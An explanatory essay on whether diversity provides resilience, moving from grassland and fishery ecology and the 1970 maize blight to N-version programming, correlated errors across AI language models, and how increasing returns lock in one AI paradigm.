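Experiments give firmer evidence of cause and effect than fishery records do. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) describes 168 plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, each nine metres square and sown with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species drawn at random from 18 prairie perennials. The researchers weeded out other plants and measured growth for ten years, during which growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold. Stability, defined as the mean weight of the plants divided by its standard deviation, was about 70 per cent higher in plots with 16 species than in plots with one. Individual species, however, became less stable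 as the number of species around them grew.

Tilman and colleagues found no sign that species compensated for one another more in the diverse plots. They attributed those plots' greater stability to averaging and to higher yields, because a fluctuation of a given size matters less when the mean is larger.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion with more data. They used records up to 2018 from Cedar Creek's large experiment, along with a second experiment called BioCON and surveys of nine natural grasslands, and split asynchrony into averaging and compensation. Compensation made communities more stable, but it increased little or not at all with diversity. Averaging increased strongly with the number of species in both experiments and in the surveys.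 In BioCON, the diverse plots were still no more stable overall, because their individual species were much less stable.

So the best grassland evidence supports averaging more than insurance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the plots are small, so chance births and deaths make species fluctuate independently. They also suspect that compensation may matter more over larger areas. This complicates applying the result to technology, because products that share a design have no obvious equivalent of chance births and deaths.

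The benefit also varies between kinds of organism. *Species Richness and the Temporal Stability of Biomass Production* reanalysed 27 experiments and found that more species made grassland steadier but had very little effect on communities of algae. *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* gives clearer support for insurance, finding that diverse communities of marine bacteria were steadier and more productive in a fluctuating environment.

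Insurance may also work across space, if different species do the same job in different places. Brunner, Hagan and colleagues (2026), in *From environmental heterogeneity to stability*, tested this by hanging 150 plastic panels at 50 sites off the Swedish coast in the summer of 2022 and letting barnacles, sea squirts and other animals settle on them. After 34, 47 and 60 days, they sampled the 43 or 44 surviving sites. The weight of animals differed more between sites with different environments. At 34 and 47 days, this difference was smaller where different species had taken over at different sites. At 60 days, the estimated insurance effect was still positive, but the true effect could easily have been zero.

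They also simulated communities of 20 species at 50 sites. The benefit shrank as the species' preferred conditions overlapped more, and vanished when they overlapped completely. The insurance hypothesis predicts this pattern, but Brunner and colleagues' description of their results as "strong support" seems a little generous, because the estimates varied widely between simulations and their range included zero even when there was little overlap.

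### The maize epidemic of 1970

In 1970 an epidemic of southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop, which had many varieties but little response diversity. To produce hybrid maize seed, breeders must stop the plants from pollinating themselves, which they had done by paying people to remove the tassels. Seed companies avoided this work by using plants with "Texas cytoplasm", a type of genetic material outside the cell nucleus that makes the plant male-sterile. By 1970 roughly four-fifths of American maize carried it, and it also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes the blight.

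Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different names and different nuclear genes, but most of these hybrids shared the cytoplasm that made them vulnerable, which a count of varieties would have missed. The industry recovered quickly because breeders still had seed lines with normal cytoplasm and could go back to removing tassels. Losing 15 per cent of one harvest was serious, but the shared cytoplasm had also saved labour, and a modest reserve of the older seed was enough to prevent several more years of losses.

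### When diversity does less than it seems to

Ecologists once assumed that complex communities were stable, because so many natural ones were complex. McCann recounts how Robert May challenged this in 1973 using model communities with random links between species. May found that more diverse communities were less likely to return to balance after a small disturbance. In the standard version of the result, a community of S species is almost certain to be stable only if s√(SC) is below 1, where C is the proportion of possible links that exist and s is their typical strength. If s is 0.2 and a quarter of the possible links exist, the limit is 100 species.

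Real food webs are not random, and Peter Yodzis found that models based on them were generally more stable than May's. The two sides were also partly talking about different kinds of stability. Lehman and Tilman concluded that both had been right, because diversity makes a community's total steadier and its individual populations less steady. Ives and Carpenter (2007) wrote in *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems* that there are several kinds of stability, each with its own relationship to diversity. Even the finding about individual populations depends on the measure. *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities* (2026) found that diverse communities usually had steadier populations when the study used the average number of species present. The relationship became increasingly negative when the study counted every species seen over the years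 and gave more weight to dominant ones.

May's result still matters wherever the parts affect one another. Averaging assumes that the parts vary independently, but if they are closely linked, each new part also adds a route by which disturbances can spread.

Some methods also overstate the portfolio effect. A common one compares the variability of the whole with the average variability of its parts. But large populations are often steadier than small ones in proportion to their size, so one big population would provide some of the same benefit. At Cedar Creek, variance rose roughly as the mean to the power of 1.6. At that rate, ten equal populations that vary independently would together be 3.2 times as steady as one of them, but a single population ten times as large would already be 1.6 times as steady. Having ten populations instead of one of the same total size would therefore only double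 the steadiness. In 2013, the ecologists Sean Anderson, Andrew Cooper and Nicholas Dulvy compared the common method with one that accounts for population size, using data on salmon, moths and reef fish. The common method usually gave the larger effect, although the two roughly agreed for salmon.

Planting a mix of crops for stability can lower the average yield. Suppose a farmer has one variety of maize that averages 10 tonnes a hectare and another that averages 8, both with a standard deviation of 2, and their yields vary independently. Planting half the land with each lowers the average to 9 and the standard deviation to about 1.4. Whether it is worth losing a tenth of the harvest to reduce the swings by 29 per cent depends on how bad a poor year would be. A family that might starve would probably accept the smaller harvest, but a large company with savings might not.

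From 2001 to 2005, the Cedar Creek plots with 16 species produced 180 per cent more plant matter than the average plot with one. This doesn't show that diversity avoids this trade-off, because a farmer would plant the most productive species, not an average one. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* (Loreau, 2010) describes a heated dispute over whether diverse plots did well only because they were more likely to include a highly productive species, which ecologists call the sampling effect. Later analyses found that most of the gain came from species using resources in complementary ways. The distinction matters outside ecology because a sampling effect is a reason to try many designs, but not to keep them all once the best is known.

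Diversity may also be a disadvantage at first and an advantage later. *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios* (Greene, Hall and colleagues, 2010) found that, among nine Bristol Bay sockeye populations, those with more varied life histories grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. The sample is small and the finding is a correlation, but it is the closest example in this literature of a loss to one generation that benefits later ones.

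### Mosquitoes

The portfolio effect protects anything diverse, including what people want to get rid of. Killeen and Reed (2018) argue in *The portfolio effect cushions mosquito populations and malaria transmission against vector control* that this is one reason malaria is so hard to eliminate. In many parts of Africa, bed nets and indoor spraying have greatly reduced *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that mostly bites people indoors. But *Anopheles funestus* has become highly resistant to the usual insecticides, and *Anopheles arabiensis* often bites outdoors and can live on cattle. Different species also peak at different times of year, so no single month is ideal for spraying against all of them.

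Killeen and Reed present no new data, but a simple calculation illustrates their logic. If each mosquito species has a 20 per cent chance of evolving resistance to an insecticide, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so rises from 20 per cent with one species to 59 per cent with four. Because of this response diversity among mosquitoes, they recommend combining several control methods and expecting less from each than the models predict.

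The calculation is the same for salmon, but the goal differs. Diversity helps when one survivor is enough to keep something valuable going, and it hurts when one survivor is enough to cause the harm. Anyone who borrows the insurance argument therefore has to decide which case applies, and can't use ecology to decide it.

### Applying the argument to technology

The argument carries over to technology only if the systems respond differently to the same shock. The maize epidemic shows why a list of product names is poor evidence of this. Better evidence is how the systems performed when conditions were bad for at least one of them, and whether AI models respond differently in such conditions is an empirical question. Past performance is also limited evidence. Thibaut and Connolly note that nearly all the theory assumes that populations fluctuate around a steady average, but technologies improve,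 spread and disappear. A low correlation over the last five years may not last once every supplier has copied the same improvement.

The systems must also be able to replace one another. A cow can eat whichever grass has grown, but a hospital whose software has failed can switch to another supplier's only if its staff can use it, its records are compatible and the supplier has room for another customer. Suppose two suppliers each serve 90 hospitals and could serve 100. If one fails, the other can take on only ten more, leaving 80 of the 180 hospitals without working software. The performance-enhancing effect depends even more on switching, since users have to move to whichever system is currently doing best.

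Finally, diversity protects only against shocks that do not hit everything at once. Investors call the risk that remains in a fully diversified portfolio systematic risk, and adding more assets does not remove it. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, both will fail in the same year about once in 400 years. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that something they both need will fail, such as the electricity grid, they will fail together at least once a century on average. Adding eight more systems that need the same grid would not change this. Once there are two or three good alternatives, extra money may be better spent on a backup generator than on another system.

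## Whether different AI models fail independently

A second AI system is a useful backup only if it is likely to be right when the first one is wrong. Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three of every million runs.

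### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Airbus was already using two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

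Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all turned up at both universities, so using two didn't help. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, in which case the errors left in a well-tested system would be the ones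 it is most likely to share with others.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its supporters were unhappy even with this, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used 23 models, five coding agents (programs that let a model write and test software) and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on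 exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a trio using a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and two sound ones could easily outvote it. Almost a third of the trios still failed, typically on about 420 inputs, presumably because two of their three programs had made the same mistake about circles.

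### Wrong answers in common

Language models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-rating task. On the leaderboards, they measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard from the company HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

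Sharing a provider raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard with the necessary data. Higher accuracy separately raised agreement. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, about six times the effect of sharing a provider. On HuggingFace the figure was 5 points.

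One especially unusual pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A customer who bought both models as a precaution against wrong answers would have had almost no protection, despite using two suppliers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They began with a standard correction for chance:

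κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, κ (kappa) is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

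One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. When a large Qwen model marked answers without an answer key, it judged a small Qwen model to be 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41).

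*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between providers and levels of capability. It tests models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. Changing provider made almost no difference among frontier models (the most capable ones), whose errors had an average correlation of 0.42 when the judges came from different providers and 0.40 when both were Google's Gemini models. The correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, but the experiment could not identify why.

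### Similar writing and shared mistakes

Most of these tests have right answers, but in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 71 and 82 per cent. When advertising a phone case, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suspected that the companies had trained their models on overlapping data or on text written by other models, but could not check because the training details are private.

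The figures are less dramatic than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the only comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Answers to the same prompt typically scored about 0.7 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, and about 80 per cent of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models compared time to a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also favour that metaphor.

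Models that write alike need not fail alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether they do. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, and compared all 703 possible pairs. Their measure was compression distance:

Distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

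C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of texts x and y joined together. Compression software shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so a second text adds little to the compressed size if it repeats the patterns of the first. Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each. The distance between them is 0.2 if they compress to 1,200 bytes together, and 0.9 if they compress to 1,900 bytes.

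Two texts can also seem close because they use the same characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the characters in each answer 20 times and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could predict. The remainder reflects how each model puts text together. Before this correction, greater distance between models was associated with slightly more joint failure, and afterwards it was associated with less.

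They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. They corrected this share for chance using the pair's error rates and how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answers.

Pairs of models that generated text more differently made fewer errors in common. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the partial rank correlation between this difference and joint error was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The average score for joint error fell by almost half, from 0.167 in the closest band of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant, but stayed above zero, the score that independent models would have. The correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining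 variation in the pairs' ranks, so the difference in how two models generate text is a poor guide to the joint error of any particular pair.

The distance in meaning between two models' answers barely predicted their joint error, which was 0.141 among the closest pairs and 0.139 among the most distant. One reason is that the similarity of two answers doesn't reliably show whether the models reached them by similar processes. Two models may make the same mistake in algebra even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

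There is also a statistical reason. Distance in meaning overlapped heavily with compression distance (their rank correlation was 0.79). The overlapping part was associated with less joint failure and the remaining part with slightly more, so the two roughly cancelled out. Tieman and Markou do not think this shows that differences in meaning are harmful. But it suggests that a hivemind score is the wrong tool for judging redundancy, whatever its value for measuring creativity.

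### Fewer independent systems than providers

The effective-number formula from ecology also works for AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Forecasting gives a more extreme result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event makes everyone wrong at once. But it would take many such events to explain so large a gap.

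| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Two frontier judges from different providers | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| One frontier judge and one open-weight judge | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three forecasting models from different providers | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Three human forecasters, if the correlation is 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Counting providers therefore overstates redundancy, at least against wrong answers. Three forecasting models from three companies were equivalent to little more than one independent model. The overstatement may also be greatest in the cases that matter most, because people who can afford several models usually buy the best ones, which seem to be the least independent.

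Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the group had useful diversity, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

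### Hard questions and partial insurance

Some of this agreement doesn't come from shared defects. Many models will get a question wrong simply because it is hard, and if the answer key is wrong, models that agree with one another may all be right. Kim and colleagues accept that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the truth, but their comparison with random guessing doesn't account for either. Tieman and Markou's correction allows for tempting wrong answers, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could still raise the scores of all their pairs.

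The format of a test can also affect whether models fail together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model. Models that tend to choose option A will sometimes give the same wrong answer for that reason alone.

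These explanations probably do not account for everything. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between leading models after adjusting for each question's difficulty, although it used only 62 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers in an answer key for estimation problems as possibly wrong. Leaving those questions out changed the models' average error by only about 5 per cent.

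A backup model can be useful even if its errors are correlated with the main model's. Suppose the main model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and a backup from another provider is equally accurate. With an error correlation of 0.42, both will be wrong on 0.1² + 0.42 × 0.09 = 4.8 per cent of questions. Independent models would both be wrong on only 1 per cent, so the correlation makes the backup less useful. But the backup is still right in about half the cases where the main model is wrong, which is valuable if someone notices the error.

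A much weaker reserve model can do nearly as well. If it is wrong 40 per cent of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.07 with the main model's, both will be wrong on about 5 per cent of questions. This gives some support for keeping older or smaller models available, but not for giving them an equal vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing frontier and open-weight judges added independent evidence but did not always produce the most accurate majority.

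Joint failures can become rarer even as correlation rises. Two models that are each wrong on 40 per cent of questions, with no correlation between their errors, will both be wrong on 16 per cent. The two accurate but correlated models are both wrong on less than a third as many. Progress may have removed the unusual mistakes first, as Knight and Leveson suspected of software testing. People who inherit better models could therefore face fewer failures, but get less help from a second model when the first is wrong.

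### Which differences help

Evidence is mixed on whether models with similar architectures share more errors. Kim and colleagues linked a shared base architecture to more shared errors, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, may not add much diversity.

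Training method may matter more. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. This is only a correlation, because nobody in these studies trained otherwise identical models in different ways and compared their errors.

Overlapping training data is the most popular explanation for shared failures, and it would explain why changing provider makes so little difference, but none of these studies isolates its effect. They also do not compare general-purpose models with models built for a single purpose, such as reading X-rays. A specialised model might have different weaknesses, or it might inherit those of the foundation model it is built on.

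The largest gap in these comparisons is that all the AI systems are language models. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a language model would fail together with a rule-based program or some method that nobody has invented yet. People who want to preserve several paradigms care most about those differences. Ron and colleagues' experiment gives some reason not to assume that such differences would be enough to make failures independent, since even people and machines can have trouble with the same geometry.

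Wrong answers are only one kind of failure, and benchmarks do not measure the risk that a supplier will go bankrupt or that a shared data centre will lose power.

Ordinary testing also cannot establish whether systems fail independently when the disasters in question must almost never happen. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. If two systems went through a million random tests without failing together, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the joint failure rate was below about three in a million. At a million decisions a day, that could still mean up to about three joint failures every day.

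## How one AI paradigm comes to crowd out the others

The studies of shared errors compared language models only with one another, largely because almost all general-purpose AI now uses a single paradigm. Economists explain this kind of dominance by increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more useful as more people use it. A laboratory that trains a transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) learns how to train the next one better. Its engineers publish software that other laboratories reuse, and universities teach students to work with transformers. Chip makers then design chips for the calculations transformers need, which makes transformers cheaper to run, so more laboratories use them. A rival design gets little of this help, even if it would be just as good with it.

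The result is path dependence, in which the options people have now depend on the order in which earlier people made their choices.

### How an early lead can decide the winner

W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described this process with a simple model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of buyers. Half the buyers are of type R, which naturally prefers A, and half are of type S, which prefers B. They arrive in random order, and each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. For a buyer of type R, the values are:

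Value of A = a_R + r × n_A

Value of B = b_R + r × n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already bought each technology. For a buyer of type R, a_R and b_R are what each technology would be worth if nobody else had bought it, and r is the value each earlier buyer adds. Type S has its own values for these terms. A type R buyer chooses B over A once B's lead in buyers is greater than (a_R − b_R)/r.

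Suppose each type of buyer values its favourite technology at 10 points more than the other, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite, so the lead goes up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. But once one technology is 11 buyers ahead, both types choose it and its lead can only grow. Reaching that point takes 121 purchases on average. Each technology is equally likely to win, and someone who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order they would arrive in, could not predict the winner.

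Without increasing returns, both technologies would survive. If popularity had no effect, each would end up with about half the buyers. If popularity made a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best sites for dams, buyers would keep returning to the less popular one.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A is worth 10 points plus one for each earlier buyer of A, and technology B is worth 5 points plus three for each earlier buyer of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 20 purchases, A is worth 30 points to the next buyer, but B would be worth 65 if the first 20 people had bought it instead. Yet each buyer chose the better option available at the time.

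Arthur warned that subsidies are a clumsy way to correct this. In the same example, paying each new buyer of B 20 points would achieve nothing, because B would still be worth only 25, including the payment. Paying 26 points would win over the next buyer, and after nine such buyers B would be worth 32 without any subsidy and would drive out A. No subsidy would let a government keep both technologies in use for long.

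These results depend on returns continuing to increase. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if people eventually learn all there is to learn about each. Different needs can also protect a minority technology. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient but the other could spin a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. An AI method that needs little data might survive in the same way among users who have little. But Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that lock-in may become more likely if buyers try to guess what others will choose, since people are reluctant to be the first users of a technology they expect to lose.

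### Reactors and keyboards

The light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water, is one of the best-known real cases of one design crowding out others. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan used Arthur's theory to explain how it came to dominate, although many considered other designs better. The United States Navy had developed it for submarines, where small size mattered more than it does on land. When electricity companies began to want reactors, American manufacturers already had years of experience with this design, and it was entrenched by the time others were ready for sale.

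It is harder to tell whether the other designs were better, because none of them had as much money and experience behind it. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors, with poor results. It ordered the Dungeness B station in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. Canada did better with reactors that use heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), and exported them to several countries. Canada's experience suggests that a determined government can sustain an alternative to a dominant design, at least when it controls a large customer.

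The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes chose the layout in 1873 because it stopped the typing bars of early machines from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made this a standard example of lock-in. He contrasted QWERTY with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

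Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed almost all of this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that August Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A 1956 study for the US government, which gave QWERTY typists extra training for comparison, found no advantage in switching. Later research found that the Dvorak layout was better by a few per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis also thought it implausible that thousands of employers would ignore an investment that repaid itself in ten days.

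They seem to have been right about the keyboard. If Dvorak's design is only slightly better, keeping QWERTY may be sensible, because retraining everyone would cost more than it saved. Modern keyboards have no typing bars to jam, so QWERTY does show that a standard can outlast the reason for choosing it. But it is poor evidence that markets get stuck with something much worse.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished between choices that people regret only with hindsight and choices that somebody could have improved on with what they knew at the time. They regarded only the second kind as a real economic failure, and thought it rare. This is a strong reply to anyone who blames the market for a bad technology, but it is less reassuring to later generations, who would have to live with a bad AI paradigm whether or not the people who chose it could have known better.

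### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had worked out most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need enormous numbers of simple calculations that can run at once, and ordinary processors do calculations largely one after another. Neural networks eventually found suitable hardware in graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games.

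GPUs greatly reduced the hardware needed to train large neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train one that learned to recognise cats. The next year, Stanford researchers trained one of about the same size on three machines with GPUs. The results neural networks achieved in 1995 therefore depended on the computers available then as well as on the approach itself.

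Hardware also helped the transformer prevail over other kinds of neural network. Its main rivals in 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at the same time, which makes much better use of a GPU, but this advantage is specific to that kind of chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that hardware built for transformers will now hold back other designs, as ordinary processors once held back neural networks. It also argues that favouring designs that suit current machines can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what those machines do well.

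Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how many functions fail, and how much others slow down, when researchers leave the usual combination of hardware and software. They took about 60 functions from each of three popular machine-learning libraries and ran them on a GPU and on a TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. With PyTorch, a library that researchers often use with GPUs, 8 per cent of functions failed at least partly on the GPU and 44 per cent on the TPU. Functions that worked on the TPU were often very slow. One that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. With JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, only 3 per cent of functions failed even partly on the TPU.

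These numbers are for software from 2023, and engineers may have fixed many of the faults since. But both chips are common, and two large companies have strong reasons to make them work. A researcher whose idea needs a chip that few people use would probably have more trouble.

### Has AI research become narrower?

If increasing returns are pushing AI towards one paradigm, published research should be getting less varied. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They used topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group. They then measured the diversity of the 557 usable topics in several ways, including with Stirling's index.

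By most of their measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, even though the volume of research more than doubled between 2017 and 2020. The field was still more varied in 2020 than before the deep learning boom.

Klinger and colleagues compared AI papers that had at least one author from a company with papers that had none. In equal-sized samples, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and making GPUs run faster, and did relatively little on symbolic methods or healthcare. However, when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published, the difference between companies and others was often not statistically significant. Research from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley was among the least diverse,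 along with that from Google and Microsoft. Keeping research in universities would therefore not guarantee diversity, particularly if most of the money went to the most prestigious ones.

Newer studies find narrowing in computer science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers in five fields. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how unequally 7.2 million computer science papers were spread over keywords. Its measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords account for nearly everything. The coefficient was stable from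 1990 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years.

Lu and colleagues also report that 54 per cent of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. That is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected if every move began or ended in AI and equal numbers moved in and out. The net flow into AI was still considerable, at least about 70,000 out of 919,000 moves.

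Much of this narrowing happened because computer scientists turned to AI, whose share of the field's publications rose from 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues found that AI researchers produced more new ideas than the rest of computer science and abandoned fewer, so the shift doesn't mean that AI itself became narrower. However, the supply of new ideas in AI fell after each breakthrough.

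Within AI, research on language models has grown very quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, though this was still only 19 per cent of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, also increased rapidly over the same period, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

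All four studies measure what papers are about, which is an imperfect guide to paradigms. Papers that use transformers to study proteins, traffic and poetry would look diverse, even though a flaw in the transformer could affect all of them. The studies also leave out unpublished company research. They give good evidence that research attention has become more concentrated since about 2017, but weaker evidence about how many ways of building AI are still actively pursued.

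### The alternatives

Several other designs had funding by the end of 2025. IBM had released language models built mostly from state-space layers, which keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. Inception, a start-up that builds diffusion models for text, had raised $50 million. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build models of three-dimensional space, had raised $230 million. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was leaving Meta to start a company working on world models. Google DeepMind had combined language models with symbolic reasoning to solve geometry problems. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, had started a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

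These designs differ from ordinary language models to very different degrees:

| Alternative | What it changes | What it usually shares with ordinary language models |
|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | How the model keeps track of earlier words | Training text, chips and often some transformer layers |
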